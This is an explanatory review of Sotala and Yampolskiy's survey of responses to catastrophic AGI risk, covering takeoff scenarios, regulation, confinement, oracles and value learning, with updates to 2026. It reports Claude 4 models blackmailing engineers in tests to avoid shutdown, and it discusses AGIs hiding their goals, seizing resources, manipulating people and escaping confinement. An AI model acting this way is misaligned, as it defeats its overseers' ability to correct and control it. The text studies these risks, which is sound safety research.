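# Sotala and Yampolskiy's Survey of Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk

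## What is the survey, and how was it made?

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), reviews proposals for dealing with the danger that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might harm humanity on a global scale. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, first published it as a technical report in July 2013. The physics journal *Physica Scripta* published a revised version online on 19 December 2014, as part of its January 2015 issue. That version has 33 pages and 314 references. Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into actions by society, external limits on an AGI, and features of an AGI's own design, and they evaluate each group.

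Kaj Sotala is a Finnish researcher who had worked at MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Sotala (2013) announced the report in a blog post, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, expressing more pride in it than in any earlier paper and reporting having done "the vast majority of it". Both kept working on the subject. Yampolskiy later edited a collection of 28 chapters, including one by Sotala and one by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had also helped get the survey into a journal. In *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, Häggström (2018) predicted that the field would soon treat the book as essential reading.

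MIRI had a stake in the subject. Its executive director, Muehlhauser (2013), wrote that it began in 2000 on the premise that creating "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably benefits people, might be an unusually efficient way to do good. It was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013, relied entirely on private donations, and had just shifted from building a movement to doing research. Muehlhauser listed the survey among six research papers from the first half of 2013. The other five dealt with mathematical logic, decision theory and the economics of self-improving machines, so the survey was the only one a newcomer could use as an introduction.

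Newcomers needed a survey because, around 2012, the discussion was scattered across books, conference papers, philosophy journals and blogs. For example, the survey's reference list includes eight works under the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, of which one is a chapter in an academic book and the other seven have only a web address. Researchers on the moral behaviour of machines were split into two communities, one concerned with existing systems and a smaller one concerned with AGI. Mainstream academics generally did not regard AGI as a serious threat. When presenting an early version of the survey, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012), in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, reported that they had never met anyone who knew all the proposals in it, and that they had not known them all themselves.

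Smaller catalogues already existed. Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) covered many of the same ideas in seventeen pages, from a ban on faster processors to sealed hardware, legal integration and Asimov's laws of robotics. Sotala's description of the 2013 report as the first comprehensive survey of the field seems fair if the emphasis is on "comprehensive".

### The case for danger

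Sotala and Yampolskiy define AGI as a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. A chess program is narrow AI, however well it plays. They draw this distinction for simplicity and doubt that the real boundary is so clean. A catastrophic risk is one that might do serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. An existential risk threatens human extinction.

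They also limit the survey to AGI that causes harm its owners never intended, though they mention that AGI might put people out of work or give its owners overwhelming military and economic power.

Part of their argument doesn't depend on a leap in machine intelligence. Employers automate work when a machine does it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. Narrow AI often needs heavy redesign for each new task, so the remaining jobs increasingly require flexibility, which raises the reward for building flexible machines. Once AGIs exist and do most jobs better than people, they make more and more of the decisions. They may start out as obedient tools, but if they later stopped obeying, a society that depended on them would find them very hard to replace.

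The rest of the case concerns how quickly AGIs might gain power, which Sotala and Yampolskiy classify using a scheme from AGI researchers Stephan Bugaj and Ben Goertzel. In a "soft takeoff", AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep intervening. In a "hard takeoff", an AGI gains effective control of the world too quickly for people to do so. Bugaj and Goertzel limited a hard takeoff to months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy extend the limit to a few years, arguing that society might fail to react properly even in that time. This broader definition makes a hard takeoff more plausible, which matters when comparing their view with other people's.

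They describe three routes to a hard takeoff, which could feed into one another:

- **Hardware overhang.** Computers may become powerful enough for AGI well before anyone writes the software. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity ran from 10¹⁴ operations per second (the roboticist Hans Moravec) to 10¹⁷ (the philosopher Nick Bostrom), and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 managed about 10¹⁶, though in units that do not convert reliably. If the software came late, there might be cheap hardware waiting for thousands or millions of copies.
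- **Speed explosion.** An AGI that thinks at human pace designs faster hardware, moves onto it, and needs less time for the next generation. To take invented numbers, if the first round lasts two years and each later round half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into four years. Physical limits would end the process at some point, and dependence on human factory work would slow it.
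- **Intelligence explosion.** An AGI designs a smarter AGI, which designs a smarter one still. Yudkowsky thinks this likely, because a mind that could edit itself would be improving the very process that produces improvement, something evolution and human education have hardly touched.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also report disagreement. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, argues that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to improve itself in isolation, though he allows that a community of trading AGIs could leave humans behind. The economist Robin Hanson expects that AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years, but still sees this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. A soft takeoff might also turn into a hard one after, say, ten years, when people have stopped worrying.

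### The figure of ninety-nine

Sotala and Yampolskiy use a calculation to show how slow progress can mislead. If humans and machines share the work of developing better AI, they say, halving the human share might at most double the speed, but cutting it from 50% to 1% could make development "ninety-nine times faster". That figure is wrong. They refer to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up.

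Take the time an all-human project would need as 1. If people do a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest *s* times as fast as people would, the project takes

time = *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*

In the most favourable case the machines' share takes no time at all, and only *h* is left. Then:

- with 50% human work, time = 0.50
- with 1% human work, time = 0.01
- gain = 0.50 / 0.01 = 50

So development becomes 50 times as fast. The figure of ninety-nine probably comes from using a project in which people do everything as the baseline. Compared with that, a 1% human share gives 1/0.01 = 100 times the speed, which is ninety-nine times *faster*, but the comparison in the text starts at a 50% human share. Even 50 is an upper limit, because it assumes that machines do their share instantly. If they work a hundred times as fast as people, the project takes 0.505 of the all-human time with a 50%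 human share and 0.0199 with a 1% share, a gain of about 25 times.

A model of takeoff that uses the published figure will be off by a factor of about two, but the warning still holds. Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of development, and nearly all the remaining speedup comes from automating the last few per cent of human work. Development could therefore look slow for a long time and then speed up abruptly. Whether the human share can fall to 1% at all matters more, and this kind of arithmetic can't settle that.

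### Why powerful would mean dangerous

The speed and influence of AGIs do harm only if AGIs have the wrong goals or pursue the right ones in the wrong way. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Bostrom, who argue that some behaviour is useful for almost any goal. More resources help with nearly everything, and an agent has reason to protect itself because it cannot pursue its goal if it no longer exists. An AGI that reasons like the rational agent of economics would therefore tend to copy itself, break into other machines, take resources without regard for anyone's safety, and improve itself even if its designers never planned for that. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else", so an AGI could harm people without malice.

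This argument is theoretical and applies to an AGI only to the extent that the AGI resembles such an agent. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that the right design might partly avoid the behaviour.

Yampolskiy had shown how the obvious reply, giving the machine good goals, can go wrong. He imagined a superintelligent machine told to make all people happy. It might kill everyone so that no unhappy people remain, lobotomise everyone, or surgically fix a permanent smile on every face. The survey describes a similar machine that satisfies everyone's preferences by altering their brains until they want only what is easiest to supply. Sotala and Yampolskiy draw the thesis of the *complexity of value* from such examples. It holds that human values are too many and too intricate for any simple moral theory to capture, so a machine that followed such a theory exactly would produce results people would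 hate.

A machine with most of our values might be good enough. People in different centuries have valued very different things, so a small core of values might do, although nobody has settled what belongs in it. Yudkowsky answers that value is also *fragile*. An AGI with all our values except novelty might fill a solar system with minds that live through one ideal experience over and over.

The complexity thesis has better support than the fragility thesis. Sotala and Yampolskiy can cite experiments in psychology and neuroscience which suggest that people value more than pleasure and often do not know their own values. They have only thought experiments to support fragility. Yet the danger depends heavily on fragility, because complex values would be much less of a problem if a rough copy of them were good enough.

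Sotala and Yampolskiy end their case by arguing that a few safe AGIs are not enough. A proposal must also offer a way to make sure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do much damage. They think people often forget this condition.

### From draft to journal

The survey grew out of an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, "Artificial intelligence safety engineering", which appears on pages 389 to 396 of the collection *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. Sotala and Yampolskiy name it as the source in their opening footnote, and it is number 304 in their reference list. It is easy to confuse with the catalogue of responses to the "singularity paradox" that starts on page 397 of the same book, which looks much more like a forerunner but is not in the reference list.

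In November 2012 Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser opened their draft to comments on LessWrong, a community blog where many people interested in MIRI's work wrote. Readers had one week, until 23 November. The three hoped to publish the paper in the sequel to the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. To avoid annoying a future publisher, they hid the draft again while they incorporated the comments.

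The report came out the following summer without that publisher. On 8 July 2013 MIRI (2013) announced that it was publishing the text itself because, at 60 pages, it was too long for a journal. Sotala counted 82 pages, and in a blog post that month Häggström counted 78, including 19 pages of references. MIRI's figure probably leaves out the references. By then Muehlhauser was no longer an author, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thank him in the journal version for "extensive assistance throughout the writing process".

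Häggström's post recommended the report as compulsory reading for AI researchers. Eight months later, on 17 March 2014, he organised a meeting on emerging technologies and the future of humanity at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences in Stockholm. Baum, who spoke at the meeting, describes *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies* (2014) as part of a series of papers that grew out of the talks. *Physica Scripta* published the series, which is how the survey came to appear in that journal. The editors received the manuscript on 15 April and accepted it on 13 November after two anonymous reviews.

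In May 2015 the journal printed a correction that reissued 33 entries of the reference list, all by Goertzel, Hanson, Yudkowsky or the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Anyone checking the sources needs the corrected entries. In the original list, for example, the citation for Yudkowsky's line about atoms points to a blog post on the fragility of value instead of the book chapter that contains the line. The correction does not change the figure of ninety-nine. The material appeared again in 2017 in the Springer book *The Technological Singularity*, with the risks in one chapter and the responses in another.

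The journal version differs from the report in content as well as layout. Sotala and Yampolskiy removed the "simulation argument attack", a proposal to restrain an AGI by getting it to suspect that it lives in a simulation. They also explained "catastrophic risk" in the abstract, whereas the 2013 abstract used the term without explanation. Many sentences in the journal text omit second authors, so "Goertzel [115] suggest" refers to Goertzel and Joel Pitt, and "Yampolskiy [305] note" to Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. The plural verbs suggest that someone dropped the second names when converting the citations from names to numbers.

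One large gap in the survey is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, while the journal was still considering the manuscript, and soon became the best-known book on the subject. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite it as important and acknowledge that it contains further proposals, but write that the publication schedule left them no time to take it properly into account. They added a few references from 2013 and 2014, but the survey, published in January 2015, mostly describes the field as it stood when they wrote the draft.

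### How the authors chose and judged

The survey is a narrative review, in which Sotala and Yampolskiy chose and discussed sources by their own judgement. They describe no search procedure, databases, search terms or cut-off date, and give no count of what they read and rejected. A systematic review would include all of these so that others could repeat the search.

Sotala wanted the report to cover every major kind of proposal, even if it missed some examples, and said that they had tried to find most of the examples too. The journal text makes a more modest claim, describing its proposals as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". Sotala and Yampolskiy left out work on machine ethics that seemed to them too focused on narrow AI, including most of the writing on military robots, which deals mainly with safe behaviour on the battlefield. They did not select sources by prestige, so a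 blog post could get as much room as a journal article. This suited a field in which people developed so many of their ideas on blogs.

Public comment partly made up for the missing procedure. The acknowledgments name about fifty people, in addition to the users of LessWrong, and the survey discusses proposals by many of those named, including Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard, Omohundro and Mark Waser.

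Such readers could catch a misreading of their own work, but they were less likely to notice that a proposal from outside their circle was missing. The survey doesn't describe a search method, so nobody can tell whether Sotala and Yampolskiy overlooked a missing paper or deliberately excluded it.

Each of the thirteen main groups of proposals ends with a passage headed "our view", which separates the authors' verdicts from their summaries. When Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser presented the draft, they told readers that the comments came from "an SI-ish point of view", SI being the Singularity Institute, MIRI's old name. The journal text has no such notice, though it lists MIRI under the title as Sotala's affiliation.

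## What does it say about society's responses and outside limits on AGI?

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort society's possible responses into five groups: do nothing, integrate AGIs into society, regulate research, enhance human beings, or give up the technology. They reject the first and the last. They think integration can work only if someone already knows how to build safe AGIs. They support regulation but doubt that anyone can enforce it, and they expect enhancement to provide extra time at best. They likewise think outside limits on an AGI are worth having against weaker systems but can't be depended on.

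### Doing nothing

People favor doing nothing about AGI risk for several reasons. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought AGI was a remote prospect. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards ethical concern as too scarce a resource to use on unlikely futures. Others expect AGI but see no special danger in it. Blay Whitby, who writes on the ethics of computing, points out that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that the combined intelligence of a society will always exceed that of a single computer. A few accept even the worst outcome. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, citing child abuse, rape and racism, argues that human extinction would not matter if machines carried on only what is good in humanity.

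Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that anyone who ignores the risk completely must be confident of at least one of four things:

1. AGI is a very long way off.
2. AGI would bring no major risk.
3. Hardly any useful work is possible yet.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

On the first, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that experts disagree so widely about dates that expertise doesn't seem to help, so nobody can be confident that AGI is near or far away. On the second, they say that an AGI could be dangerous without being a genius. AGIs of human ability that could copy themselves and coordinate better than people might gain a great deal of influence and come to make up most of the collective intelligence that Heylighen relies on. On the third, they say that early research might show whole classes of design to be unsafe, which is worth knowing before companies invest in them. On the fourth,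 they cite Bostrom, who suggests that very intelligent successors might lack consciousness, or have no use for humour, love or art.

This argument defeats only total neglect. Someone could hold none of the four beliefs with confidence and still think the risk too small to spend much on. The comparison with asteroids is more useful here. Sotala and Yampolskiy take their figures from the astronomer Bill Napier. Many models give one civilisation-threatening impact per 500,000 years or more, though some cannot rule out one per 100,000 years. At the higher rate,

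chance per century ≈ 100 / 100,000 = 0.001 = 0.1%

At one asteroid impact per 100,000 years, the chance of an impact within a century is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰, or slightly under 0.1%. At one per 500,000 years, it is about 0.02%. People generally think asteroid defence is worth studying despite these odds, and AGI within a century seems far more likely than an impact.

The comparison is uneven because an asteroid impact is a disaster, while the arrival of AGI need not be. A fairer version multiplies the chance of AGI this century by the chance that AGI, once built, causes a catastrophe. If the first is only 10%, the second has to reach just 1% for the product to match the asteroid risk. That is a low threshold, so the conclusion still holds, but it is only that the topic deserves study. Astronomers also know how to look for asteroids, and the comparison gives no reason to think that early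 work on AGI would be equally effective.

### Would law and property be enough?

Advocates of integration accept that AGI may come within decades and want institutions to be ready for it. Moravec would tax the machines to support people and legally require AGIs to be safe and subservient. Hall wants relations between people and machines to rest on property and reciprocity.

The most developed argument is in Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. A sensible migrant looks for cheap goods, demand for their skills and little fear of theft, rather than inhabitants with particular values. Hanson argues that while robots are about as capable as people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be like someone choosing a country to retire in, with little to sell but able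 to live on what we own if the law protects it. Hanson expects it could, provided the robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves". In a very rich economy, even a small share would pay for a comfortable life.

Some people add an argument from comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by trading. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but by 1924 the internal combustion engine had cut that to fewer than two million. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. The same could happen to people. Suppose a machine does a person's daily work for $2 and the person needs $10 a day to live. An employer will still hire the person at $2, but the worker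 will starve despite the gains from trade.

The horses show that wages won't protect us. They don't refute Hanson, whose retirees live on property, because horses never owned any.

So the argument turns on whether AGIs would leave human property alone. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on LessWrong, gives a first approximation of when they would not. A powerful agent takes property if

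value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what the owner would produce with it

As AGIs surpass people, the right-hand side becomes small by comparison, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the cost of taking. Hanson's shared law might keep that cost high, since an AGI that helped to rob humans would weaken the rule that protects its own holdings. The reply's author came to agree partly with Hanson. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not address this point, saying only that AGIs might have no reason to keep powerless humans around and might replace them with better trading partners.

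Human legal systems have often protected one group's property while taking another's, so AGIs could deny humans this protection without endangering one another. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" also reports a comparison between humans and retirees, whom the young allow to keep their wealth. But AGIs would not expect to become human, as the young expect to become old.

The survey's best reply to Hanson assumes that AGIs would obey the law. An AGI much smarter than its customers could respect every property right and still leave them with almost nothing through voluntary contracts, by talking them into bad trades or selling them something addictive. It might also change what people want, as advertising and mass media already do on a small scale. A law against such manipulation would need enforcers who could recognise it and cared about stopping it, which brings back the question of values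 that Hanson hoped to avoid.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, hopes that fostering good values in society will lead AGIs to reflect them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt this will work, because societies can't reliably instill values even in humans. Most cult members eventually leave, and one review found that therapy may make psychopaths more dangerous by improving their social skills, though a footnote cites a more optimistic review. An AGI with the wrong goals might also conceal them by behaving well throughout its upbringing.

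Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integrating AGIs into society requires a soft takeoff and strong enforcement. Even in a soft takeoff, AGIs would eventually become too powerful for human police to control, so the enforcers would have to be safe AGIs. Anyone who could build safe AGIs would already have solved the harder problem, and Sotala and Yampolskiy would rather work on that problem directly.

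### Regulation, with little hope of enforcing it

Proposals for regulation range from committees to treaties. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox want review boards, like those that oversee medical research at universities, that could do anything from supervising research more closely to banning it. The most detailed plan, by the lawyer Grant Wilson, is a treaty under which a body of experts would decide whether research raised a "reasonable level of concern". States would have to regulate or suspend any research that did. The law professor John McGinnis opposes regulation and wants governments to fund safety research.

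Review boards and funding could both serve what Bostrom calls differential technological progress, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But it is hard to tell which technologies are dangerous and which are protective. Better computer networks, for example, might give a hostile AGI more machines to seize, or they might be harder to attack.

The objections to enforcement are serious:

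- A single country that stays out might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the first to build AGI could gain an immense military and economic advantage.
- AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, so it is easier to develop in secret.
- Nobody has found a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so it is hard to write a law that says what it forbids.
- Companies race as well as countries. The economist James Miller notes that each developer may take a risk on the reasoning that someone else will take it first.

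Miller suggests that a country losing the race might start a nuclear war. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, is more hopeful and proposes machine inspectors that could see everything but report only violations, so that a state could admit them without giving up its secrets.

Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation anyway, because many technologies have come under international regulation and because an arms race seems to them one of the worst possible scenarios. The first reason is weak, since they name no examples in their verdict and a little earlier cite nuclear disarmament and climate change as cases where cooperation has been very difficult. The second is stronger, because even a small chance of preventing a race is worth having if the race is bad enough. But they also warn that limits on research in one country might encourage others to hurry. Their support therefore has to depend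 on how the rules work, and they leave open which approach would be best.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation of AGI unlikely in the near future. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a US testing scheme for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence. According to a bulletin from the law firm Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed an earlier signing over worries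 about American competitiveness and cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

The government has been tougher in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders can't easily judge it because the White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Cooperation between allies is also shaky. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

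Much of this supports the survey. The review period was cut by two thirds before the scheme began, for fear of falling behind. But the difficulty of defining AGI has mattered less than expected, because officials can test for one dangerous ability without defining AGI.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also worried that developers would see regulation as a nuisance and fears about AGI as overblown. Some of the most powerful developers now ask for rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. This contradicts the worry, at least among company leaders, but it fits Miller's account of the race, since a company that fears its rivals has good reason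 to want a rule that slows everyone.

### Enhancing humans to keep up

Advocates of enhancement want to raise human abilities to match those of AGIs. Kurzweil expects people to start by connecting their brains to computers and eventually move to *mind uploading*, transferring the information in a brain to a computer so that the mind runs there. The neuroscientist Randal Koene thinks uploading is more feasible and reliable than designing a safe AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising form of enhancement, because the biological parts of a partly enhanced brain would hold back the rest.

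The most attractive use of mind uploading is to gain time. If the first uploads were a research team running a hundred times faster than normal, the team could do a century of thinking about AGI safety in a year. It would also hold great power, so everyone else would have to trust it completely.

Uploads might not stay like us for long. Hanson argues that employers would copy the best workers, so uploads who didn't mind being copied or deleted would come to dominate the population. Bostrom imagines people handing over one skill after another to unconscious modules until nobody experiences anything. Moravec, though an advocate of uploading, thinks uploads could compete with AGIs only by becoming radically non-human.

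Uploading must also come before AGI to be of much use. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Yudkowsky's argument that AGI may be easier, just as it is easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. They also offer an analogy in favor of uploading, that someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. They leave open which will come first and conclude that uploading might reduce the AGIs' initial advantage and give other measures more time to work, though AGIs would probably overtake the uploads in the end.

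The evidence since then favours Yudkowsky's side. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes real progress: scientists have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit-fly brains, and the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, tracing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Wiring alone isn't enough either, and no method can yet record every signal from nearly all the neurons of a whole brain at once, in any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than the huge amounts of computing power that Sotala and Yampolskiy expected uploading to need.

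Lifelike behaviour can hide how far brain emulation still has to go. In September 2026, after researchers had released a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026) had to explain in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring of a worm's brain to a simulated fly's body and training an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly, even though no animal with a worm's brain and a fly's body could exist.

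The experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected whole-brain emulation to arrive in the distant future or after AGI, if it arrives at all. Some thought that AI might speed it up. In that case, AGI would help produce the uploads that were supposed to prepare us for it.

### Giving the technology up

The oldest proposal is to abandon the technology. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested giving up at least some AGI research. The environmentalist Bill McKibben cites as precedents China giving up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries abandoning the pesticide DDT and the gases that damage the ozone layer.

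Sotala and Yampolskiy find these examples weak. China and Japan did not give up their technologies permanently, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. DDT and the gases had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably doesn't. The sociologist James Hughes adds that a ban drives research abroad. He also rejects the ban on biological weapons as a model, because countries could give up the weapons and keep peaceful biotechnology, while AGI research has no similar line between peaceful and dangerous work. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider a ban viable, because nobody has ever permanently given up a technology with such general uses.

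Sotala and Yampolskiy extend this verdict to limits on hardware, where it fits less well. Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, wanted to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but later stopped believing this could work. The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the more practical argument that progress in chips depends on a few very expensive factories, which are easy to regulate and impossible to build in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy report this argument without answering it.

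Export controls have since shown that governments can use the bottleneck in chip-making, as Branwen argued. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which is possible because so few companies can make them. Finished chips are easier to hide than factories, though. In December 2026, PBS News reported, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia told the US Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. The controls also restrict a rival's supply while leaving American companies free to build, so they are part of the race that Sotala and Yampolskiy feared, not a precedent for giving up AI.

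### Limits from outside, and machines as police

If society can't stop AGI, the people building it might still restrain it through *confinement*, which means keeping it in a restricted environment with limited access to the outside world. Sotala and Yampolskiy find a near-consensus among earlier writers that such external constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones.

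They still cautiously recommend work on confinement. A team that built an AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, and its system might be weak enough for simple precautions to hold. Cheap, ready-made confinement software would make the team more likely to take those precautions. But installing it could also give the team a false sense of security, because they might feel they had done their duty. Confinement is also much less reliable when added to a finished system than when built into the original design.

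Even good confinement makes an AGI less useful to its owners than one that can act freely, so competition would tempt them to loosen the restrictions. Confinement protects the world only if every project that succeeds in building an AGI uses it until somebody can build safe AGIs.

Another idea is to have AGIs guard one another, because humans may be unable to supervise something far smarter than themselves. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, proposed a chain in which each system checks a slightly more capable one, with humans at the bottom. He admits that one bad link could break the chain. If each of ten links worked 95% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

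Hall prefers a community of AGIs of roughly equal ability that would stop any member that went wrong, as do Goertzel and Pitt. Such a community might notice a dangerous takeoff sooner than people would, though a more capable AGI could outpace it.

A community of AGIs that police one another protects people only if most of its members already have values compatible with human ones. Otherwise the majority might unite against humans or enforce the wrong rules very efficiently. Having more AGIs doesn't help much if they all have the same mistake in their goals, because none of them would see it as a mistake. Such shared flaws may well occur, since Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AGI designers to borrow heavily from earlier systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore treat mutual policing as a way of applying internal constraints, which must first make the individual AGIs safe.

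## What does it say about making AGI safe by design?

Sotala and Yampolskiy think external limits can't contain an AGI much smarter than the people controlling it, so they look for lasting safety in *internal constraints*, features of an AGI's own design or motivation. They sort these into six groups. They most favour AGIs that learn what people value. They reject reinforcement learning as a route to safety and see AGIs that only answer questions as a temporary aid. They regard formal proof as the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, though they suspect it may be impossible.

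Sotala and Yampolskiy borrow Yudkowsky's distinction between technical and philosophical failure. In a technical failure, the code doesn't do what its developers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the developers build the wrong thing, so it helps nobody even if it works as intended.

### Machines that only answer questions

An *Oracle AI* is a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that one could be safe if it were "just a calculator" and people made all the decisions. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that even such an oracle might slant its advice towards getting more computing power, because that would help it answer accurately. An oracle built to answer as many questions as possible might steer people towards asking easy ones.

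Sotala and Yampolskiy worry more about the owners, who would be as tempted to free an oracle as they would be to free a confined AGI. In any contest where speed matters, the side that waits for human approval tends to lose. Trading programs already bought and sold within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each deal. The US military planned for the operators of robot weapons to stop giving each order and instead supervise, stepping in when something went wrong. Miller adds that someone close to death might rationally free even a dangerous AGI for a small chance that it would save them.

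Keeping a person in charge may also achieve little if that person always agrees with the AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a warning that doctors could find it difficult to challenge the recommendations of APACHE, a program that advised them, as their profession came to trust it. Officials who follow procedure to avoid blame would have an even better excuse if they followed an AGI. Because these are examples rather than measurements, the argument that people may defer to an AGI is less well supported than the argument about owners.

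Owners have since given AI systems more autonomy, much as the survey predicted. In January, Fortune (2026) described a race to build increasingly autonomous agents that do things like book flights. The survey's main examples were trading and war, but convenience has been enough to motivate owners too.

The change from answering to acting also exposed a gap in safety training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That had been enough when people mostly chatted with models, but when testers gave the Claude 4 models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

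The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to reverse the trend. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in it. It could help researchers, or check an agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with two main precautions. The training data record most text as "someone claimed this", so that the system has to explain human goals instead of adopting them. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after people hear it, so it doesn't encourage the system to steer them.

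This is a serious answer to the worry about slanted advice, since an oracle with no stake in the outcome has no motive to seek more computing power. But it doesn't change the owners' incentives. The 2025 proposal concedes that a bad actor could turn the system into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal, following its advice and reporting back the results. The 2026 guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agent either. Sotala and Yampolskiy had rejected oracles as a complete solution for this reason, but accepted them as a stepping stone.

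### Learning what people value

An AGI that acts freely needs safe motives. *Top-down* approaches start from an ethical theory and build a machine to follow it. Asimov's three laws of robotics are too vague to program and, once made precise, often contradict one another. Classical utilitarianism would allow a machine to rewire people's brains for constant pleasure. Goertzel tried "maximize happiness", found it inadequate, and added growth and then choice. Sotala and Yampolskiy think all such formulas fail because human values are too complex for them to capture.

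*Value learning* avoids writing the formula in advance. In a design by the researcher Daniel Dewey, the AGI starts with a range of possible *utility functions*, each of which scores outcomes by how much people might want them, and gives each a probability. It updates the probabilities as it learns about people. In the simplest version, it chooses the action with the highest average score:

expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each utility function × its score for the action)

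To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AGI must decide whether to clear a wood to build houses. It thinks there is a 60% chance that people would prefer the houses and a 40% chance that they would prefer to keep the wood. It can also ask them and do as they wish, but it loses one point for the delay.

| Action | Score if people prefer houses (60%) | Score if people prefer the wood (40%) | Expected value |
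|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the wood | 10 | −50 | −14 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 9 | −1 | 5 |

A machine that acted on its best guess would clear the wood, but the value learner asks first because a mistake would do so much harm. With these scores, it prefers to ask whenever its confidence that people want houses is between 10% and 98%.

The AGI can also learn what people prefer by watching them. Suppose a protest against cutting down a wood is 20% likely if people prefer houses and 90% likely if they prefer the wood. After seeing a protest, the AGI lowers the probability that they prefer houses from 60% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.36) = 25%.

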